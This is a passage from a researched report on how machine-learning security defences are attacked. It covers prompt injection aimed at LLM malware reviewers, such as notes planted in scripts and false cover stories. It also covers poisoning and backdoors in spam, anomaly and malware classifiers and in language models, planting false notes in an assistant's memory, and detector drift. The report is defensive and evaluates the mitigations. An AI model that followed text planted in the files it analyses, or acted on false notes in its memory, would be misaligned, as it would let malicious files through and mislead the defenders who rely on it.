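| Tags and a warning | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Tags, warning and phrase filter | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Tags, warning and limited answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

On average, limited answers worked better than the phrase filter, but that average includes two kinds of misleading text that hardly ever worked and that an attacker would soon stop using. Against the most effective text for each task, the filter did about as well as limited answers on summaries and recommendations, and apparently better on labels. The gap on labels could be partly chance, because each of the main rates has a margin of error of seven to nine percentage points. Pandey and Bhujang did not test the two defences together, which would be the obvious next step.

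All of these results come from one model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which was small, inexpensive and nearly two years old when the study appeared in May 2026. The rates show that the attacks can work, but they are a poor estimate of how a newer or larger model would perform.

The study also shows how quickly such results become outdated. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings, and it predicted that the plain order would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier. The order hid none from the real model, probably because its developers had trained it to resist that well-known phrase. A security team relying on the older findings would have tested for the wrong attack.

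### Sparse comments and large files

In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on its network, found scripts containing thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers in several languages. For *Adversarial deception* (2026), Cloudflare's researchers inserted similar notices into 100 scripts that they had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, then sent the scripts to seven models in 18,400 requests.

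The models detected 67.3% of the untouched scripts on average. Detection fell to 53.3% when the notices made up less than 1% of the file, and rose to 99% when they made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare concluded that a few notices can make a model more likely to judge a script benign, while heavy repetition exposes the attack.

File size could explain much of this pattern. With or without notices, the models caught nearly all scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those larger than 3 megabytes. A notice of a given length makes up a smaller share of a larger file. The group in which notices made up less than 1% of the script would therefore contain many large scripts that the models were likely to miss anyway, and the group in which they made up more than a quarter would consist mainly of small ones.

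Comparing scripts of similar size avoids this problem. When Cloudflare did this, adding 20 notices raised detection by 4.9 percentage points in at least one size group. The better evidence that notices can work comes from a single cheaper model, whose detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with 20 notices. Across the whole set, burying the malicious code in a large file helped the attacker far more than the notices did.

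Cloudflare describes the seven models only as four fast, inexpensive systems and three flagship ones, so outsiders cannot tell how old they were or repeat the test. The test set also contained no harmless scripts, so the 99% detection rate might come with many false alarms, particularly for legitimate programs whose developers leave notes for AI coding tools. Cloudflare acknowledges that models could misclassify such programs.

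Fetterman examined text that attackers had written themselves, in 84 samples from four malware families collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In Talos's tests, the best techniques moved the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Even this rate is useful to an attacker, because the attack takes almost no effort to repeat. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance, an attacker who sent three differently worded files would get at least one through about 73% of the time.

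Fetterman adds that defenders can always detect the misleading text because it has to be readable. This is convincing for a comment addressed to AI systems, since few ordinary programs contain one, but less convincing for the cover story that Choi and colleagues wrote to read like product documentation. A defender could easily find that text and still not know that it was false.

### Separating claims from facts

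Instructing a model to distrust the file helps, but it still misses many malicious files. Choi and colleagues added a prompt telling Gemini that the attacker controls the text and metadata in a file and that it should verify any claims they contain. The number of malicious files it classified as benign fell from 29 to 15 out of 35. Putting tags around the evidence also gives limited protection, because an attacker can imitate the tags, as the developers of macOS.Gaslight tried to do.

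A defender can also remove text before the model reads it. Cloudflare recommends deleting comments from scripts, which would have removed the messages in FRUITSHELL and GuardBreaker without affecting the code. This does not work on Skynet, where the message is part of the program's data, and it does not suit logs, where the field containing the message may also contain the evidence of an attack. Defenders who delete comments should keep a copy of them, since an instruction for an AI system to ignore a file is a good reason to investigate.

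Choi and colleagues propose that ordinary software check the claims in a cover story before the model sees them. If a file contains the name of a well-known company, for example, the software can look for that company's digital signature. It would then label the claim as verified, unverified or contradicted and pass it to the model. This is the most promising of the proposals, because the model would no longer have to guess whether the story is true. But Choi and colleagues have not tested it, and some legitimate programs have no signature to check.

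Limiting a model to a few permitted answers prevents it from writing a vague or misleading summary and makes its output easier for other software to process, but the model can still pick the wrong answer. Pandey and Bhujang also suggest requiring the model to cite the log fields that support a benign verdict, and preventing it from recommending inaction unless software can check the evidence for it. They did not test either restriction.

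### When the model refuses or fails

A refusal gives the defender no information about whether a file is safe. BugsToday recommends that a refusal trigger escalation, and the same rule should apply to an analysis that stops early or produces unreadable output. The rule is simple to program and would defeat both GuardBreaker and macOS.Gaslight even if their messages affected the model exactly as intended.

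In Cloudflare's experiment, some flagship models returned garbled text or refusals when a script contained 1,000 or more notices. Cloudflare excluded malformed responses from the figures it used to compare different proportions of notices. That is reasonable for studying how a model judges a script, but a security team needs to know how often the whole system fails to stop a malicious one. The miss rate should include malicious files that the software lets through when it cannot read the model's answer.

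Attackers could also use escalation to waste analysts' time. They could send many harmless files containing text that provokes a refusal. ESET warns that they might also cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review. Sending refused files to a sandbox first would keep many of them out of the analysts' queue.

### Keeping detectors that do not read text

Apple's built-in malware scanner identified macOS.Gaslight by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file. A hash check does not interpret text, so a message inside the file cannot mislead it. But it recognises only exact copies, so changing a single character would give the file a new hash.

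Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice-president for AI, recommends a wider mix of defences that includes behavioural analysis, reputation systems and sandboxing. He adds in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* that some of these may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells layered security products, so this advice suits its business. Cisco, Cloudflare, Check Point and SentinelOne also sell security products and benefit from interest in new threats. However, Check Point and Cloudflare's accounts are more credible because both companies published results in which the misleading text failed.

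Misleading text can affect even detectors that do not read it. Microsoft's Windows Defender detected 39 of the 50 Windows samples that Choi and colleagues used, but missed 10 of those 39 after the researchers added the cover story. They attribute this to changes in the files' structure and contents, which disrupted the patterns that Defender looks for.

The cover story does not change what a sandbox records, but attackers also try to evade sandboxes. Skynet first checks for signs of a virtual machine, and a program that detects one can stop before it does anything suspicious.

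## Poisoning: corrupting the data from which a defence learns

Poisoning corrupts what the defence learns, so that it gives wrong answers later, whereas evasion and prompt injection have to work again on each malicious item. The material used for poisoning may look innocent, and can be a harmless program, an ordinary junk email or a click on "not spam".

Attackers poison defences for three purposes:

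- to cause so many false alarms that people abandon the defence or lose messages they wanted
- to move the boundary between harmless and malicious until a planned attack falls on the harmless side
- to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's output only when a chosen trigger is present.

Users soon notice a flood of false alarms. A gradual shift in the decision boundary is harder to notice, and a backdoor may have no visible effect until the attacker uses it.

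### How attackers reach the data

An attacker can rarely edit a company's training data but can often add to it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, compare this to having "append" permission without "write" permission.

Attackers can poison training data most directly through malware collections. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that defenders often gather training samples from web repositories and honeypots, decoy systems that attract attacks. Security companies also acquire files from shared threat feeds, which accept uploads from many users and label each file by running several antivirus engines on it. An attacker who uploads a file once may reach every company that trains on the feed.

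User reports let an attacker influence the labels as well as the content. A detector that learns from live traffic takes training data from anyone who can send it a request. Outsiders may be unable to alter a language-model assistant's training data, but if the assistant saves notes between cases, text from a malicious file or log entry can end up in those notes.

### Turning a spam filter against wanted mail

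Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in wanted mail. If p is the share of spam messages that contain the word and q the share of wanted messages that do, the basic score is

p / (p + q).

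The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it classifies messages scoring up to 0.15 as wanted, those above 0.9 as spam and the rest as "unsure".

The attacker sends junk messages that contain a whole dictionary. The victim correctly labels them as spam, and the filter learns that every word in them is a sign of spam. A few messages are enough. In an invented example, a filter that has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 wanted messages then learns from 101 dictionary messages, about 1% of the new total.

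| Word | Wanted messages with it | Spam with it, before | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "invoice" | 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| a supplier's name | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

The 101 new messages affect rare words most, because they far outnumber the earlier messages containing those words. The names and technical terms that mark a message as genuine business mail tend to be rare.

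Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a collection based on the emails of the energy company Enron. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of wanted mail. The attack used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, which worked better than a standard English dictionary because they included slang and common misspellings. But when the attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together, so even a simple limit on message length would have made this version of the attack harder to carry out.

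A focused attack needs less text. A company bidding for a contract might send the customer junk mail containing the names of a rival's products and employees, so that the customer's spam filter learns to block the rival's bid. Nelson and colleagues added 300 such messages to a 5,000-message inbox and tried to block 20 particular emails. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in each target email, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

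A proposed defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message's effect before the filter learns from it. The defender trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains another on the same 20 plus the candidate, and compares their errors on 50 further messages. The defender repeats this with five random samples and rejects the candidate if it does too much harm on average. Every dictionary-attack message reduced the number of wanted messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those values caught all the dictionary-attack messages and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

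RONI failed against the focused attack because a message that makes the filter block one future email may not cause errors on the 50 test emails. To detect the attack, the defender would need to include an email similar to the rival's bid in the test, which would require knowing what the attacker wanted to block.

Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's thresholds after each round of training. This kept wanted mail out of the spam folder, but even with 1% of the training messages poisoned, the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

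### Moving the boundary a little at a time

Kloft and Laskov studied an anomaly detector simple enough to analyse exactly. It calculates the mean c of n past data points and accepts a new point if it lies within a distance r of c. The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point outside that range, so they send a harmless point at the edge of the range, in the direction of the malicious one. The detector accepts the harmless point and includes it in the mean, which moves slightly towards the malicious point. The attacker then sends another point at the new edge.

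How fast this works depends on what the detector does with old data. If it keeps everything, the first added point has a weight of 1/(n + 1), the next 1/(n + 2), and so on. Each moves the mean by r times its weight, so k points move it by

r [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + k)] ≈ r ln(1 + k/n).

If the detector instead gives each new point a fixed weight of 1/n and lets old data fade, each added point moves the mean by r/n, so k points move it by kr/n. The table shows how many points an attacker needs for n = 1,000 if no other traffic arrives.

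| Distance the mean must move | Detector keeps all data | Each new point has fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | about 197 | 180 |
| r | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 5r | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

Forgetting old data helps a defence follow changes in normal behaviour, but it also makes the defence easier to mislead. Kloft and Laskov found that the attacker made linear progress whichever old point the detector discarded. In simulations with many features, replacing the stored point most similar to the new one was even less secure than letting all old data fade equally, although it had looked safer because it preserves variety.

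Keeping all the data gives little protection against attacks that start close to the boundary. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 types of real web-server exploit against a detector trained on genuine web requests, and the exploits lay 0.06r to 0.18r outside the accepted range. At those distances, the two kinds of detector are almost equally easy to mislead. The researchers had adjusted the exploits to match common features of harmless requests, which probably brought them closer, but a competent attacker would do the same. In another test, with 250 training requests, replacing at most 35% of them, or about 88, was enough to make the detector accept the exploit.

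These calculations assume that the attacker knows the detector's current state exactly. Kloft and Laskov defend this assumption by arguing that someone who can observe the same traffic can build nearly the same model. The same slow approach may also work against drift monitors that learn what is normal from recent data.

### Limiting an attacker's share of the data

Ordinary traffic pulls the mean back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points, and the rest scatter evenly around the original mean. Once the mean has moved by D times the radius, each attack point still pushes it r/n further, but each ordinary point pulls it back by Dr/n on average. The two effects balance when

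ν = (1 − ν)D,  or  D = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the mean by about 0.053r on average, however long they continue. Moving it by 5r would take 83% of the traffic. Keeping all the data gives a much weaker guarantee, because it only slows the attack.

For the 20 exploits, an attacker would have needed to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. That could be too expensive on a busy public website, but one compromised machine might generate enough on a quiet internal server.

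The limit holds only while the detector keeps accepting ordinary points. As the accepted range moves, some ordinary points fall outside it, and the attacker's share of the accepted data rises. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a safeguard that stops learning and restores a safe earlier state if the false-alarm rate exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.5%. They suggest holding back new data for a period such as 24 hours so the defender can estimate the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from that data. For one exploit, they predicted that an attacker would need to control 15.2% of the traffic. In simulation, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

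This safeguard makes good use of the error rate that a security team can most easily measure, but legitimate changes also raise false alarms. If a company introduces new software, the detector may stop learning just when it needs to adapt, and an administrator will have to decide whether the change is legitimate.

Spammers have tried to move the boundary of a much larger system, Gmail's filter, by reporting massive numbers of spam messages as "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), by Bursztein of Google, describes at least four such large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but does not report whether any of them worked.

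Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user or internet address can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report. But he also describes a black market where attackers buy accounts and addresses to get around such limits. A cap on each account limits an attacker's total share of the training data only if fake accounts are expensive enough.

His other recommendations apply to the retrained model. Engineers can run it alongside the old one on the same traffic and investigate large differences. They can also require it to correctly classify a fixed, carefully chosen set of attacks and normal messages before release. The fixed set is especially useful against slow poisoning. If an attacker shifts the boundary slightly each week, each model may differ little from the previous one, but errors on the fixed set can accumulate until someone notices.

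### Poisoning a network detector over several weeks

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) used data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main connection points. Their detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. It learned four such patterns from traffic volumes recorded every five minutes, then raised an alarm when later traffic departed too far from them.

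The attacker controls one connection point and plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. In the week before the attack, they send junk traffic along the same route in widely varying amounts. PCA fits its model to variation in the traffic, so it learns to treat large swings on that route as normal.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Junk traffic that increased the volume on the route by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. The most effective method was to add more junk when the route was already busy. This worked better than adding junk at random times, but the attacker had to know the current traffic level.

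In a slower version called Boiling Frog, the attacker increased the poisoning over several weekly rounds of retraining. Each new model classified slightly more traffic as normal, which made the next increase less noticeable. An increase of 5% a week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading the detector after three weeks. A network's traffic can easily grow that much for innocent reasons, so a rule that flags any 5% increase would produce many false alarms.

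Letting PCA use more patterns did not help. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) instead used robust statistics, which limit the effect of extreme values on an estimate. For example, the values 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 have a mean and median of 10. If an attacker changes the last value to 60, the mean rises to almost 20 while the median stays at 10. A detector that replaces ordinary PCA with a robust method resists poisoning better and raises fewer false alarms when poisoned.

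Robust statistics help defend against attacks that rely on a few extreme measurements. They offer less protection when the attacker controls much of the data or keeps each value within the normal range. Even with a robust detector, defenders need to limit how much of the training data comes from any one source.

### Planting a backdoor through a threat feed

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the defence to work normally for everyone else. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, showed how to do this without controlling any labels:

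1. The attacker chooses a trigger, which is a particular combination of feature values that they can give to many programs.
2. They add the trigger to harmless programs and upload these to a threat feed.
3. The feed's antivirus engines correctly label the programs as harmless, and a security company trains its classifier on them.
4. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. The attacker adds it to malware, which the classifier then passes.

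Checking the labels would not stop this attack, since every label is right. Severi and colleagues chose the trigger using SHAP, a method that estimates how far each feature pushes a model towards one verdict or the other. They built some triggers from values that gave the model little evidence either way, so that the poisoned files could easily outweigh what it had learned. They built others from combinations already common in harmless software. These were harder to spot, but the poisoned files then had to outweigh a lot of genuine data.

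The main tests used EMBER, the public dataset of Windows program features, with 600,000 training files. Poisoning 6,000 of these files (1%) with a trigger of eight features out of 2,351 made a decision-tree classifier catch less than 3% of the triggered malware that it would otherwise have caught. Its accuracy on normal files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so an auditor who measured only overall accuracy would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

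That result assumes the attacker can set any feature to any value found in harmless files. An attacker who needs the program to keep working can make far fewer changes. Severi and colleagues built a tool that could reliably alter 17 features, and the attack was weaker when limited to these. At the same 1% share, the classifier still caught about 56% of malware carrying one of the more effective triggers. Raising the share to 2% made the attack about as strong as the unrestricted version had been at 1%.

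They also ran altered programs in a sandbox. All the harmless programs that the tool successfully altered kept their harmless label, but only 61% to 66% of the altered malware still worked as malware. This would inconvenience attackers but would hardly stop them, because they could test their files and release only those that worked.

Severi and colleagues then tried to remove the poisoned files before training. The most successful filter, an isolation forest, flags items that are easy to separate from the rest. The table shows its results when the attacker poisoned 1% of the data using the 17 features. The detection rates are for triggered malware that an unpoisoned classifier would have caught.

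| Classifier and trigger | Caught before filtering | Poisoned files removed, out of 6,000 | Harmless files also removed | Caught after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, unusual values | 59% | 6,000 | 11,184 | 99% |
| Decision trees, common combination | 83% | 204 | 8,927 | 84% |
| Neural network, unusual values | 41% | 6,000 | 14,512 | almost 100% |
| Neural network, common combination | 85% | 175 | 13,289 | 80% |

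The filter removed every file with an unusual trigger but almost none of those with a common one. Concealment made the attack less effective in this test, as the common combinations let only about one in six malicious files through. It weakened the attack less for PDF files, where a common combination in 1.5% of the training data reduced detection of triggered malware to 21%. This took at most 150 poisoned files, since the whole PDF collection contained only 10,000.

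Even the filter's successes depended on an assumption about which features the attacker would target. Severi and colleagues applied it to the 32 features that mattered most to the classifier. When they applied it to all the features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned Windows files.

The percentages are hard to apply to a commercial product. Severi and colleagues say that security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, so poisoning 1% would mean uploading at least 100,000. An attacker could automate the uploads, but that many files might attract attention. The experiments also do not show whether success depends on the number of poisoned files or on their share of the training data.

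### Backdoors in language models

For language models, there is evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model adjusts in training. Although the larger models trained on much more clean text, 250 poisoned documents reliably planted a backdoor at every size, while 100 did not work.

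The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, about one twenty-second of that share, but the attack was equally effective on both. The backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

This result weakens the case for limiting an attacker's share of the data. A rule that no source may provide more than 0.1% of the text would be far too loose if 250 documents are enough. Large training sets are also less reassuring, because adding clean data did not weaken the attack. Kloft and Laskov's limit still applies to the detector they studied, because ordinary data continually pulls its mean back. A backdoor, however, depends on a trigger that ordinary documents hardly ever contain, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor.

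The 250-document backdoors caused a denial of service in which the model stopped giving useful output when the trigger appeared. In a tool that triages alerts, an attacker could put the trigger in a malicious file to make the analysis fail. Escalating failed analyses, as with refusals, would keep the file from being missed. A backdoor that produced a convincing "benign" verdict would be more dangerous, and the 250-document figure does not show how many documents that would take.

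### Tracing data and stored notes to their source

Provenance checks record where each training item came from, who submitted it and who labelled it. They are most useful against backdoors in shared feeds, where the files are harmless and the labels correct, so the defender has to look for suspicious sources. A company might delay training on files from new accounts, or look for unrelated programs uploaded by the same few accounts. If it later discovers a malicious source, it can remove that source's files and retrain.

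Companies could train classifiers only on trusted files, but those classifiers would probably raise more false alarms because they would see fewer kinds of harmless software. Severi and colleagues explain that companies use public feeds largely because this software is so varied, including custom programs and many versions of popular ones. Companies can reserve their smaller trusted collections for testing models trained on public data.

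Provenance also matters for an assistant's stored memory. Suppose an attacker writes in a log entry that the security team has approved nightly transfers from a certain server. An assistant that summarises the entry might save this claim as a note, then rely on the note a week later to close an alert about stolen data leaving that server. The attacker has to mislead the assistant only once, and a prompt-injection filter may find nothing suspicious in the later alert.

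Notes are easier to repair than a trained model, because a person can read and delete them. The assistant's developers can store the source with each note and prevent the assistant from using notes from untrusted files or logs to justify a benign verdict. They can also give each note an expiry date, so that an undetected false note does not influence decisions indefinitely.

A version of RONI could also test notes. Before saving a note, the software would run the assistant on known attacks with and without it, and reject the note if it reduced detection. The experiments on spam, network traffic and malware do not show how well this would work for memory, but RONI's failure against focused attacks suggests a likely weakness. A false note about one server would not reduce detection in a test that contained no attacks on that server. For notes that create an exception, the test should therefore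 include attacks involving the machine, user or activity that the note would exempt.

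## Drift: how a detector loses accuracy as software and attacks change

A detector can lose accuracy even if nobody tampers with its training data, because the software and attacks it faces keep changing.

### Three kinds of drift

Let x be an item's features and y its correct label, malicious or harmless. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, distinguish three kinds of drift by which probability changes:

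- Covariate shift changes p(x), the mix of inputs. For example, a new version of Android adds functions, and the detector starts to see apps with combinations of features that were absent from its training data.
- Label shift changes p(y), the share of malicious items. A large phishing campaign might raise it from one message in 100,000 to one in 1,000.
- Concept shift changes p(y|x), so that the same features come to mean something else. Suppose only support staff used a certain remote-control program, and then intruders began installing it too. The program is identical, but its presence is now a sign of attack.

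Label shift can leave both error rates unchanged, but it changes the share of alerts that are genuine. In the earlier example of 10 million events a day, that share was about 1%. If one event in 1,000 were malicious instead of one in 100,000, it would be about half. Covariate shift reduces accuracy only if the detector misjudges the new items. Concept shift is harder to handle, because an unchanged detector gives the same features the same verdict as before, even when that verdict is no longer correct. The three usually occur together and are difficult to separate in a finite sample, so security researchers tend to call all of them concept drift.

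Studies differ on whether malicious or harmless software drifts more. Alam and colleagues found that their models were less confident about malware than about harmless apps, and concluded that drift mainly affects malware. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of Android apps from each year with those from 2013 and found that harmless apps had changed more. Both findings can be true, because a harmless app can change a great deal without resembling malware, while a small change to a malicious app may be enough to get it past the detector.

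### Attackers abandon what gets caught

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, contrast malware detection with speech recognition, where pronunciation stays fairly constant. Malware changes partly in response to detection. Once a detector blocks a program, its developers have a reason to rewrite it, and the versions still in circulation are increasingly those the detector misses. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) identifies changes within malware families as the main source of drift. These include new functions, new ways of disguising code and adaptations to different environments.

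Results from Saul and colleagues show how much these changes within families matter. They trained a decision tree on the static features of Windows files that had appeared by September 2019, then tested it on each of the next 12 months without retraining. Weighting their miss rates by the share of malware in known and new families gives an overall miss rate of about 5% in the first month and 17% in the last. About three quarters of the misses in that last month came from families in the training data, for which the miss rate had risen from 3.6% to 15.3%.

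Saul and colleagues' behaviour-based rules, with Gemini deciding doubtful cases, missed between 3% and 7% of malware from known families throughout the year. They suggest that attackers need more effort to invent a new way of hiding files or surviving a restart than to alter static features. Nobody was trying to evade these experimental detectors, so a widely used product could lose accuracy faster.

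### How careless tests hide drift

Researchers often test classifiers by cross-validation. They shuffle the data, divide it into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until each part has served as the test set. Because the data is shuffled, the classifier can train on samples newer than those it is tested on. A classifier trained on a malware family's June variants will probably recognise its March variants, but a detector deployed in March could not have been trained on the June ones.

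Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. The harmless and malicious items in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by their use of recently added functions.
3. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware, which they estimated at about 10% for Android apps.

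They applied these rules to 129,728 Android apps, training on those from 2014 and testing month by month on those from 2015 and 2016. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of flagged items that are malicious:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The area under the curve of monthly scores, which is close to their simple average, summarises the two years. The table compares DREBIN with MaMaDroid, a classifier that models which functions call which.

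| Test | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time-ordered, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Time-ordered, 90% malware in training and testing | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In the realistic test, DREBIN missed about half the malware on average and MaMaDroid missed about 80%. The last row comes from a test with 90% malware, where a program that flags every app has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. At 10% malware, the same program would have an F1 of 0.18. The high scores in the last row are therefore weak evidence that either detector withstands drift.

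Time-ordered testing can also change which detector looks best. A deep-learning classifier scored 0.64 over the two years, but DREBIN did better in the first few months. A team that retrains often might reasonably choose DREBIN, while one that cannot retrain should prefer the deep-learning model.

Kamol and colleagues ran a longer test on 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 because it had too few valid entries. They trained several kinds of model on apps from 2013 only. A decision-tree model using static features had an F1 of 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.36 on those from 2018 to 2025. Combining different types of features raised the F1 for 2018 to 2025 to 0.48. Scores varied widely within the two later periods. Nobody would sensibly run a 2013 model in 2025, so the early drop is more relevant to a working product than the final score.

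Even these tests may be too easy. Kamol and colleagues used a larger share of malware than some real settings contain. Like Pendlebury and colleagues, they also excluded apps flagged by only one to three antivirus engines. Such apps made up about 13% of the collection behind the *TESSERACT* test. Their labels are uncertain, but a deployed detector still has to classify them.

Language models make the first rule harder to follow. Saul and colleagues tested Gemini on files dated years before its training data ends, so that data may have included the files or reports about them. To test for this leakage, they generated new detection rules from malware first seen in 2026, after Gemini's knowledge cutoff. These rules caught 93.9% of 589 other samples from that year, compared with 94.2% in the main experiment, so leakage is an unlikely explanation for the high detection rate. The test does not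 show how the rules' accuracy changes over time, because all the new malware came from the same year.

### Correct labels arrive late

To measure a miss rate, a team needs to know which of the files it passed were malicious. Finding out can be slow because sandboxes have queues, analysts are scarce, and antivirus companies may take weeks to recognise a new program as malicious. According to *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020), the delay before labels are usable can range from ten days to more than two years.

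Suppose a company receives 100 malicious files a day, correct labels take 28 days to arrive, and the team calculates the detector's miss rate from the latest full week of labelled files. On 1 March, attackers adopt a new disguise that raises the true miss rate from 5% to 20%.

| Date | Event | Latest measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The true miss rate rises to 20% | 5%, for files from late January |
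| 15 March | The team still sees no problem | 5%, for files from mid-February |
| 29 March | Labels arrive for the first disguised files | 5%, for files from late February |
| 5 April | The team discovers the rise | 20%, for files from 1 to 7 March |
| 12 April | A retrained detector enters service | 20%, for files from 8 to 14 March |

Over those 42 days, the old detector misses 630 more malicious files than it would have at the original rate. If labels took one week, the team could replace the detector by 22 March and halve the extra misses. With the 28-day delay, the team would not have a full week of labels for the new detector until 16 May, so the team would need another month to confirm that the retraining had worked.

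Using early labels avoids the wait but introduces errors, mostly by labeling malware as harmless. Miller and colleagues studied 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between 2012 and 2014. Of those scanned more than once, 29.6% had gained at least five malware detections by their last scan, and only 0.25% had lost that many. Malware that every engine misses at first therefore gets a harmless label, and a detector that passes it appears to be correct. If the team retrains on that label, it teaches the detector that the new malware is safe.

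Miller and colleagues measured how the timing of labels affects accuracy by retraining a detector every week. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 92% of malware when they trained it on labels collected months later, but 76% when they used only the labels available at the time. Supplying the correct labels after four weeks raised detection to 80%, and supplying them after one week raised it to 84%. The 92% came from a test that kept the files in chronological order, so such a test can still exaggerate accuracy if it trains the detector on labels that weren't available at the time.

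Human review can shorten the delay. In the same study, 80 reviews a day raised detection from 72% to 89% at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. However, the reviewers were simulated and always gave the label that antivirus engines later settled on. Real analysts make mistakes, and when the simulated reviewers instead caught 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless files, detection was 82%.

Some systems train on their own confident predictions instead of waiting for labels. Alam and colleagues warn that this can reinforce a detector's mistakes, even when no attacker has corrupted the data. They cite DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector whose performance fell sharply when other researchers retested it with realistic proportions of malware.

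### Retraining on a schedule or on a signal

Most of the benefit of retraining can come from a small number of well-chosen labels. In the time-ordered test by Pendlebury and colleagues, DREBIN's F1 was 0.58 without retraining. When they labelled the 1% of apps DREBIN was least certain about each month and retrained it, its F1 rose to 0.71. This took 709 labels over two years. Labelling all 71,988 apps instead raised F1 to 0.82. At 80 labels a day, which they cite as an estimate for an average company, labelling the selected apps would take nine days and labelling all of them would take 900.

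Regular retraining does not guarantee stable accuracy, as the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) also concludes. Kamol and colleagues tested two methods that used 400 new labels a month. With static features, the better method scored 96 out of 100 on apps from 2014, 87 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 71 on those from 2018 to 2025. The other method fell from 92 to 21.

A team can also wait for evidence of drift before retraining. Error rates are a poor trigger because they depend on labels, which arrive late. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) therefore used three drift detectors that use only features. In 400 experiments on Android malware, it compared never retraining, retraining on every new batch, and retraining only after a drift signal.

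Each experiment trained a classifier to distinguish two malware families. The researchers put one family's samples in date order and divided them into batches of 50, using 30 from each batch for training and 20 for testing. The second family was a fixed comparison. The table gives average accuracy for a small neural network, with the drift detectors at settings that balance accuracy against retraining. The retraining counts come from applying the reported reductions to 92 batches, the average sequence length.

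| Policy | Accuracy | Retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 82.5% | 0 |
| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | 91 |
| Retrain when a batch contains unusually many or few outliers | 94.9% | about 32 |
| Retrain when the way samples cluster changes | 94.8% | about 38 |
| Retrain when a statistical test finds a difference between batches | 93.8% | about 28 |

The outlier-based signal avoided about two-thirds of the retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the classifier made about 51 errors per 1,000 items instead of 33, an increase of roughly half. With no retraining, it made 175, which may understate the drift because half the test items came from the family that did not change. If the original model classified all of those correctly, it recognised only about 65% of the changing family.

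Waiting for a signal of drift before retraining makes most sense when a malware family changes little. Retraining on every batch barely improved the classifier's ability to distinguish Boxer, a program that sends premium-rate text messages, from SMSreg, a family of dubious apps. But it greatly improved its ability to distinguish the spyware Malap from Agent, a family that installs other malware, so missing a signal there would leave the classifier much less accurate.

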